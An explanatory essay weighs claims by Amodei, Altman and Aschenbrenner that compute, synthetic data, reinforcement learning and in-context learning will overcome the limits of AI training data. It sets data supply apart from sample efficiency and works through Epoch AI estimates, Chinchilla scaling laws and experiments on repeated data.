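# The case by Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner that compute and new methods will overcome AI's data limits

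## Data supply and sample efficiency as two separate problems

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of human writing and use them to produce text and code. They have improved largely because developers have built bigger models and trained them on more text with more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model). Between June 2024 and January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an investment firm, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, each published a confident account of how this work would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. During the same months, critics warned that developers would soon run out of text to train on.

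One worry about AI's data is that it will run out, which is arguably the easier problem. A separate objection is that today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. Even an endless new source of text would not answer that objection.

### How models learn

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error, or "loss". Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and large training runs typically make between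 one and four.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later in training. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running a test suite or comparing the result with a known answer. The attempts are a form of synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model instead of a person.

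In-context learning needs no further training. A user can paste the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool into the prompt, and the model can then use the tool correctly. Its parameters don't change, so it won't remember the manual in a new conversation unless the user pastes it again.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the data supply comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

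Much of that text is low quality. Based on filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use only the best 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text with little loss. Repeating text offsets some of this reduction, because a model still learns from a good page the second and third time, and they estimated that this increases the effective supply by a factor of five at most. The resulting "effective" stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

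Demand for training data was growing much faster than the web. The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate they would reach 330 trillion tokens in four years, so the median forecast for using up the stock, a point usually called the data wall, was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who "overtrain", giving a smaller model extra text because smaller models are cheaper to run, would reach it sooner, in 2027 if they overtrain fivefold and in 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold.

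In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date later after other researchers showed that well-filtered web pages could work better than curated collections and that repeating data did little harm. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* moved the estimate earlier again, treating exhaustion before 2027 as plausible. Websites were also restricting access. Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 that, in the best and most heavily used web sources, the share of tokens closed to particular crawlers had risen from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% a year later.

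Demand for data more than doubles every year, so finding more human text would delay a shortage only briefly. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold larger stock would last only about three years longer. Images and video could extend the supply further. With those included, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put the total available by 2030 between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The range is so wide mostly because little is known about how useful images are for training a language model.

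None of these forecasters expected progress to stop when the supply of text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and better use of each token. That looks about right so far. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, judged that text shortages were already somewhat reducing the gains from bigger pretraining runs, but that RL and other new techniques had kept up the overall pace of progress.

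### How much text a person needs

Sample efficiency is how much a learner can do with a given amount of data. It does not depend on how much data exists, so data supply is a separate problem. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that people become reasonably intelligent on orders of magnitude less text than a model needs. Gu infers that some better combination of architecture, objective and learning algorithm must exist, because human brains already use one.

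In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated how much more language AI models train on than people take in while growing up. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for sixteen waking hours a day takes in about 210 million words in eighteen years, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore gets 150,000 times as many as the person. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is fair only near the top of his range.

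The human figure is also uncertain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from recordings of family life to between 100 million and a billion by the same age, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for a person of college age. Thirty trillion tokens are about 24 trillion words, so the ratio is very large on any of these estimates, from 24,000 with the highest to 480,000 with the lowest.

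A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has absorbed material from law, medicine and many programming languages that no eighteen-year-old has, so the two learners do not end up with the same knowledge. A reader commenting on Patel's essay pointed out that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, which makes loss a poor measure for comparing them. The reader proposed in-context learning as a fairer test, and suggested that models may already beat people at learning a new language from material in front of them. This argument has some merit, but Patel's complaint concerns training, and the two sides would need to settle whether a prompt can teach a learner as much as training can.

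People also take in far more than words. Nature reported a calculation by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that a four-year-old has absorbed fifty times as much data through the eyes alone as a model gets from 10 trillion tokens of text. Patel allows much less for the senses, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The two estimates differ because LeCun counted volume of data and Patel counted tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assume that a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, eighteen years of waking sight come to about 11 billion tokens, the bottom of Patel's range, and the ratio of a 30-trillion-token model's training data to a person's drops from 150,000 to under 3,000.

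Patel replies that blind and deaf people may lack facility with the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. This is a good answer to LeCun's figure, because if sight supplied most of the useful data, children born blind should lag far behind, and they don't. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern makes a more qualified version of the same point. Deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is often normal. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. That claim is weaker, since a child who grows up among fluent signers presumably sees a great deal of language. Blind and deaf people can also still touch things, move around,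 experiment and ask questions. Gwern notes that choosing what to learn could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts it because what children choose to explore doesn't look like especially good data.

Others think the comparison makes people look more efficient than they are because it ignores what they learned earlier. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Samuel Knoche, a writer on the forum LessWrong, answers that the teenager is fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining on the physical world. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Patel had anticipated the general point, and estimates that even all sixteen years of a teenager's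 life add up to three to four orders of magnitude less experience than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

One could also treat evolution as the human pretraining run. Patel doubts that the genome can hold enough information for this. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. This is a good argument against inherited knowledge, but people could still inherit a way of learning, as Patel accepts. That explanation amounts to saying that people run a better algorithm than models do.

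Patel's most persuasive point compares how an educated adult and a pretrained model learn a new skill, so it doesn't depend on the big ratio. The adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. As Patel describes the industry, the model learns each new professional skill from examples and grading rubrics written by hundreds of hired experts, and then from RL runs with hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. By this stage, evolution and childhood have already prepared the adult, and pretraining has already prepared the model.

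A controlled comparison points the same way. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Picture each word as a bucket and each hearing of it as a drop; the child says the word once the bucket is full. Formally, the log-odds that a child produces a word equal the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows with age t as

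θ(t) = ξ + κ · log(t/a₀) + log H

where ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, a₀ a reference age and H the number of waking hours over which the child accumulates input. The exponent κ matters most. At κ = 1 every drop is the same size, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds of producing a given word. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3. At κ = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2 to the power 11, about two thousand. He then trained small language models of the GPT-2 type on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and their values clustered around 1. Here the data and the skill are nearly the same for both learners, and the difference survives. The child data are parents' reports, though, and part of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking or simply growing up. Frank also cannot rule out that richer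 input or interaction with caregivers contributes.

So the figure of 150,000 deserves little weight as a measurement, and the gap behind it still looks real.

### Three possible answers

There are three ways to argue that data will not stand in the way of AGI, and each needs its own evidence.

Developers can address the supply problem by making more data. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens from them. But volume alone may not be enough. Forethought distinguishes data quantity (more of what a developer already has) from quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills absent from the data). Generating more algebra problems, for example, would not cover factory work.

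The efficiency answer is that models can learn more from each piece of data. Larger models do, but only up to a limit implied by the scaling laws. Training methods also improve. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, but they could not tell how much of this came from needing less data. Patel suspects that better data explains most recent progress and that sample efficiency in training has hardly improved. Forethought, which is far more optimistic than Patel about where AI is going, also thinks better data may account for a large fraction of the measured gains.

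The irrelevance answer is that nobody needs to close the gap. Patel himself makes this case well. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth hiring, but a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He thinks this works for common tasks and much less well for jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day. In a more ambitious version, inefficient models automate AI research and then discover the efficient learning algorithm themselves. Forethought defends this version by arguing that learning algorithms transfer between domains even where trained models don't. The procedure behind the game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go. The obvious objection is that inefficient learners may not be able to master AI research.

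Solving the supply problem can leave a model no more sample-efficient than before. Suppose a child learns long multiplication from fifty worked sums and a model needs a million, but all the textbooks in the world contain only a hundred thousand. A short program can write the other nine hundred thousand in seconds and check every answer. The model still needs twenty thousand times as many examples as the child, but this doesn't matter for multiplication because the program can supply them. The same inefficiency would matter for a skill whose examples no program can generate or check, such as judging which research projects will prove worthwhile in ten years, where there may be only a few hundred real cases to learn from.

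## What Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner argued

Only Aschenbrenner argued in his original text that models could learn more from less data. Amodei addressed the supply of data in 2024. When Patel raised the sample-efficiency objection with him in 2026, he accepted it but guessed that it wouldn't matter. Altman's confident post of January 2025 contains no argument about data, although he had clearly described the efficiency problem seven months earlier.

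### Aschenbrenner's trendlines and the data wall

Aschenbrenner made his case in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. By AGI he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher, and he calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used to train leading models had been roughly tripling each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms added another half, because each year developers could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. He combines the two into "effective compute" and projects it from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to the end of 2027.

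Over four years, those trends multiply effective compute by ten thousand. Aschenbrenner's best guess is a hundred thousand, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To get the extra factor of ten, companies would have to build a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he calls plausible, or find better algorithms faster than he expects. The algorithmic trend is also the less certain of the two. The best evidence for it comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and the estimate for language models has wider error bars, partly because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their improvements.

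Aschenbrenner measures algorithmic progress by the compute it saves, which is a poor measure of sample efficiency. One of his examples is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to divide compute between model size and data. Developers who applied it saved compute by training smaller models on more text.

Aschenbrenner recognized that the trend might break and thought a shortage of data was the most likely cause. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication, and public code amounted to only a few trillion. These figures imply that data would run out somewhat sooner than Epoch AI estimates, because Common Crawl holds only part of the web. Aschenbrenner wrote that without something new, progress would plateau despite all the investment.

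Aschenbrenner expected new methods partly because industry insiders were optimistic. But the insider he quotes is Amodei, who guessed on a podcast that data would not be a blocker, so the two men's confidence is not fully independent evidence.

Aschenbrenner's better argument compares how people and models learn from a textbook. A person studying a mathematics book reads a few pages slowly, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and tries problems, using feedback on failed attempts to try again until the idea makes sense. A model in pretraining reads the words once, very quickly. A person who only skimmed the book wouldn't learn much either, so part of the apparent difference between brains and models may be a difference in how they study. Aschenbrenner sees synthetic data, self-play (in which a system practises against copies of itself) and reinforcement learning as attempts to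 let models study more as people do.

This is a good argument that pretraining wastes data, but a weaker one that models will learn as efficiently as people, because a model that studies like a person might still learn much less. How efficient a model seems also depends on what one counts as data. A model that makes a thousand attempts at each problem in the book uses very little human text, but a student who needs three attempts still learns far more from each attempt. The method also depends on feedback, and most jobs have no equivalent of the answers at the back of a mathematics textbook.

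Aschenbrenner comes closest to addressing the sample-efficiency objection in a footnote. He thinks learning from a prompt is already "competitive with human sample efficiency", and cites a Google model that learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and a dictionary. But what a model learns from a prompt is temporary, and pretraining, which is permanent, is much slower. People have something in between, since they can practise what they have just read until it becomes a lasting skill. Models have no equivalent way to move what they learn from a prompt into their parameters, a gap he calls the "missing middle".

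If he is right, the problem is narrower than the huge ratio of training data suggests, because models can already learn quickly and need only a way to retain what they learn. But developers had not found a reliable way to do this by 2026. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dubois still described continual learning, a deployed model's ability to keep learning, as one of AI's biggest unsolved problems.

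"Unhobbling", a separate part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, covers changes that draw more useful work out of an already trained model, such as reasoning step by step, using tools and handling longer prompts. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while the same model, with no further training, solved between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a system that let it work as an agent. The only part of unhobbling that concerns learning is what he calls the onboarding problem. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any company documents. His proposed fix is to put the documents into a very long prompt, which gives the model information without changing how efficiently it trains.

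He admits there is "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet without becoming AGI. He gives no probability for this. A few years stuck at the data wall would use up much of the period in which he thinks AGI is likely, because he expects growth in spending, gains from specialised chips and easy algorithmic discoveries all to slow by the early 2030s.

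Aschenbrenner also argues, more ambitiously, that once models can do AI research, millions of automated researchers can remove whatever bottlenecks remain. Those bottlenecks might well include poor sample efficiency. But developers have to build the automated researchers first, and by his own account the data wall, a shortage of new training data, could prevent that.

### Amodei's bet on supply

In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Amodei what would be the cause if progress slowed before models reached human level. Amodei first suggested a shortage of data, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said the internet might hold hundreds of trillions of words, but much of that text was repetitive or written to attract search engines, and in future AI would write some of it. He said running out was "definitely possible", though he would bet against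 it.

Amodei told Lex Fridman that there were two ways around the data shortage. Developers could have models generate more data, either similar to what they already had or from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had done by learning Go entirely from games against itself. Or they could use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering; he described their output as another kind of synthetic data, combined with reinforcement learning. He guessed that one of these would work. His answer addresses the supply of data but not how much a model learns from each example, which Fridman didn't ask about.

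Amodei's confidence came mostly from experience. Critics had said that models could learn syntax but not meaning, and then that they could write a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. Each time, either scaling solved the problem or researchers found a way around it. Running out of data was the newest such objection. Still, Amodei acknowledged that "nothing but inductive inference" supported the belief that the next two years would resemble the last ten.

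Aschenbrenner makes the same argument with examples. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers thought that simply making models bigger would be impractical and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Within a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later.

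That record is a good reason to distrust people who name a task and say models will never do it. A data shortage is a different kind of obstacle, because scaling needs data. Amodei compared scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: bigger networks, longer training and more data. If one runs out, the reaction stops. So scaling can't get around a data shortage, and his argument has to rest on researchers finding another way, as they mostly have so far.

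### What Altman said about data, and where

In *Reflections* (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Most of the post concerns the company's history and his brief dismissal by its board. He doesn't mention data limits, synthetic data or sample efficiency, and he comes closest to describing a method when he remarks that OpenAI has moved on to models capable of complex reasoning. The post therefore gives none of the three answers, and it expresses Altman's confidence without offering an argument against the sample-efficiency objection.

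The claim is also narrower than it may sound. TIME reports that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That definition doesn't limit how much data a system can train on, so Altman could have argued that data efficiency was irrelevant, but he did not make that argument.

Altman discussed the problem in May 2024 at the United Nations' AI for Good summit. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether training on AI-generated text would corrupt a model. Altman replied that the quality of the data mattered more than its origin, and that OpenAI had the data it needed for its next model. He said the company had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data, but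 that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model was to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. He said the core question was "how can you learn more from less data?"

Altman treated this efficiency problem as open, saying there was still a lot to figure out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation* reported the same emphasis. In January 2025, Altman didn't say whether OpenAI had since solved the problem or had decided it could build AGI without solving it.

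A month after *Reflections*, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and the compute for running it. Going from one unit of resources to ten therefore brings the same gain as going from ten to a hundred. He added that one could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. He lists data as an input but doesn't say where the next tenfold increase would come from. Money buys chips fairly directly, and it can buy some data, for example from hired experts, but it can't buy a second internet's worth of text. A learner that needs ten times the resources for each equal step isn't very efficient, but Altman claims only that the spending still pays off.

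Later that February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without the step-by-step reasoning of its newer systems. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) described an industry facing enormous costs, diminishing returns and a dwindling supply of good data for pretraining. In April OpenAI published a conversation between Altman and members of the team that built the model. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes one speaker as saying that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, and that for some aspects of the data they were now "much more data bound". It also quotes a remark that the field was entering a stage of "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes someone saying that people "seem unbelievably data efficient".

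Neither set of notes identifies who made these remarks, so they are evidence about OpenAI's team and not about Altman. They show that people at the company consider efficiency unfinished work. At the proposed pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take 38 wins if each multiplies efficiency by 1.2, or 73 if each multiplies it by 1.1. Compute efficiency grew through similar small gains, so this approach isn't hopeless, but it would take a long time without a larger breakthrough.

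Two other statements Altman made in 2025 were mainly about compute. A forum post, *We're doing this new project called Stargate*, quotes him telling an audience at the University of Tokyo in early February that OpenAI "used to be in a paradigm where we only did pretraining", and that its new Stargate project had about 100 times the company's current computing power. In his September blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, he stressed the compute needed to train and run models. In neither statement did he argue that the data gap was closing.

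### Amodei grants the difference

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put to Amodei an objection he had borrowed from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that models train on trillions of tokens while people never see trillions of words. "So there is an actual sample efficiency difference here," he said. He called the difference a genuine puzzle but guessed that it probably didn't matter.

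He suggested an explanation from evolution. A language model starts with random parameters, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what evolution gave people. He placed pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, comparing a model's whole training set with what one child hears is misleading, because evolution has already shaped the child's brain.

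Patel returned to the analogy a few months later with his objection about the size of the genome, which is indeed too small to hold a finished network. It is even smaller than his figure of 3 gigabytes, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. But Amodei had described inherited "priors" and brain regions, which take much less space to encode than billions of finished connections. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters (the settings that govern learning) and loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to improve at.

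This milder reading of the analogy holds up, but it doesn't help Amodei's argument much. If evolution gave people better learning rules, training on more text doesn't reproduce those rules, and researchers still have to discover them or something equally good. A head start also doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so many examples to learn each new skill.

Amodei's answer to that last point is generalisation. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a wide sample of the web, began to handle tasks it had not been trained on. He expects RL to generalise in the same way when developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his account, the practice environments are meant to produce general ability, so they need not cover every piece of office software. Patel found this hard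 to reconcile with companies building environments to teach models to use Slack.

Amodei and Patel's disagreement was most concrete when they discussed Patel's video editors. Patel says his editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and that he can't teach a model the same way. Amodei replied that coding models don't need this, because they can read a whole codebase in the prompt and immediately learn what would take a new engineer months. Patel objected that a codebase is an unusually complete written record of the job. His objection is fair, because in most workplaces much of what an experienced employee knows was never written down.

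Amodei thinks longer prompts can cover much of the difference. He said a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human learning. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about 25 waking days of language, so an editor's six months would need around seven million. Patel noted that models get worse at using very long prompts, which Amodei regards as an engineering problem. OpenAI's chief scientist apparently sees similar potential. According to Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on continual learning*, he called in-context learning more data-efficient than RL.

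Amodei expects broad training and in-context learning to get most of the way to a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for very powerful AI, even if no one solves continual learning. He put the chance of such AI within ten years at 90%, and his hunch was that it would take one to three. His remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. Data limits matter most for these tasks because developers can't easily create practice for them.

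### Interests and evidence

All three had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for computing long before the revenue arrives, and Aschenbrenner's firm invests on the expectation of rapid AI progress. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said he was buying less compute than the company would need if that growth continued, because buying enough could bankrupt it if he were wrong by a single year. He attributed this caution to uncertainty about how quickly customers would adopt AI, not to doubts about the technology. His admission that the efficiency gap is real deserves some extra weight because it doesn't obviously serve his company.

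Outsiders also had little way to check this optimism, which may have reflected good internal results. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that research on getting past the data wall was proprietary and unpublished. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had several ideas for continual learning but described only one, making prompts longer.

| Author and source | Date | Claim | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
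| Altman, Digital Watch | May 2024 | The core question is how to learn more from less data | Efficiency, as an open problem |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Laboratories will probably get past the data wall, but progress could stall | Supply and efficiency, then irrelevance once AI automates research |
| Amodei, Lex Fridman Podcast | November 2024 | Synthetic data or reasoning models will probably get around a shortage | Supply |
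| Altman, *Reflections* | January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None |
| Altman, *Three Observations* | February 2025 | More spending on compute and data brings predictable gains | None; assumes the supply |
| Amodei, interview with Patel | February 2026 | The efficiency gap is real but probably doesn't matter | Irrelevance |

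## Whether compute can replace data: scaling laws and experiments

Dwarkesh Patel considers and rejects the idea that developers could close the sample-efficiency gap just by building bigger models. Larger models do learn more from each token than smaller ones. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while frontier models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse does roughly the job of one parameter, models 10 to 100 times larger might be as sample-efficient as people. Scaling laws provide a test of this idea because they predict how far extra parameters can make up for missing data.

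### How much data a bigger model can save

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula, the Chinchilla law, takes its name from a model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. A and B set the scale of these errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, halving the data error takes about twelve times as much data.

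Training compute is roughly proportional to model size N times the amount of data D, so on a fixed compute budget, a bigger model is trained on less data. At the best split, shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer changes the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the condition for this split, α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The error from limited model size, A/N^α, is then β/α times the error from limited data, B/D^β, and the two add up to (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.

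Now let the model grow without limit. The size error disappears, so the data error can rise to that whole sum before the loss gets any worse. If D′ is the amount of data at which this happens, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A model only twenty times larger, to match his count of synapses, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the constants had stopped too early. Their own estimates, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, lower the factor for an infinitely large model to 7.1.

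A model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes in 150,000 times as much language as a person does. To perform as well, an infinitely large model would still need about 17,500 times a person's intake.

This calculation assumes that the original model was compute-optimal, but developers often overtrain. The usual optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice as high as 2,000. An overtrained model has a large size error, so it has more to gain from growing:

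| Starting model | Data saving at infinite size | Remaining ratio to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, original constants | 8.5 | 17,500 |
| Compute-optimal, re-estimated constants | 7.1 | 21,000 |
| 10 times the optimal tokens per parameter, original constants | 34 | 4,400 |
| 100 times the optimal tokens per parameter, original constants | 204 | 700 |

Patel's conclusion still holds, but the margin depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Much of the saving in the last two rows comes merely from reversing the developer's decision to train a small model on extra data.

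The Chinchilla law is least reliable for a huge model trained on little data, which is the case this argument depends on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its predictions were off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. The law treats the error from limited model size and the error from limited data as independent, but their measurements show that adding parameters and data together helps more than the law predicts. They therefore raise the sum of the two error terms to a fitted power. This changes the constants in the formula for the saving, but not the formula itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when models reread a small dataset, the penalty for scarce data grew with model size, while the Chinchilla law predicts the same penalty for every size. If anything,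 the savings in the table are too large.

All this counts against bigger versions of the same model but not against new training methods, because the constants describe one way of training. A method that halved B would cut the data needed about twelvefold, and one that raised β would help more as datasets grew. Patel thinks humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and Aschenbrenner could agree, since he expects developers to get past the data wall by finding a better curve.

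### Reading the same text again

Repeating data is the simplest way to use compute in place of new data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs. They compared two models of 8.7 billion parameters trained for the same number of steps, one on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens and the other on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

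They summarised the falling value of repetition in a formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data:

D_eff = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The fitted value of R*, which sets how quickly repeats lose value, is about 15. At that value, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than sixteen fresh passes.

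In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that after 16 epochs returns "diminish extremely fast to nil". His wording is close to the paper's, and he puts the turning point in the right place. But on this formula the seventeenth pass is still worth over a third of a pass over new data, and a pass doesn't fall below a twentieth of that value until about the forty-sixth.

Repetition can also do harm, which the formula doesn't allow for. A model trained too many times on a small dataset starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each extra pass does more damage than the last, especially to large models with little data. But *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. Sixteen epochs is therefore a rough guide from one set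 of experiments, and a frontier developer with trillions of tokens might be able to go further.

Muennighoff and colleagues also showed how much compute it takes to make up for limited data. With 100 million unique tokens, they got their best results by using 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and epochs. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute. Mixing in Python code took less compute and could double the effective amount of data, even on tests of ordinary language, but it requires finding other data.

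### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Patel estimates that a person takes in the same amount of language by age eighteen, although web text is quite different from what a child hears and reads.

The standard approach of adding epochs and parameters soon failed. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorised the text. Kim and colleagues fixed this mainly by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. For their largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. Bigger models then kept improving, and the standard approach would have needed 2.09 times as much data to match the best of them.

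Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the saving reached a factor of 3.75. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave 5.17. The paper leads with 5.17, but 3.75 better reflects what the method has achieved.

Users don't need to run all those models. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text together, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the improvement. More surprisingly, a fresh copy of a single model did better than that model when trained using its output. Altman had doubted that training on generated text would be the best method. It may not be, but in these experiments a model's own output helped a new model learn more from the same human text.

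Later work reported higher figures. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for a total of 960 epochs. They saved a copy of the model every two epochs, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combined the predictions of many copies. They report a 12.9-fold data saving against a public baseline. Their ordinary ensemble already reached about tenfold on the same measure, so the new techniques added roughly 30%. These figures are hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

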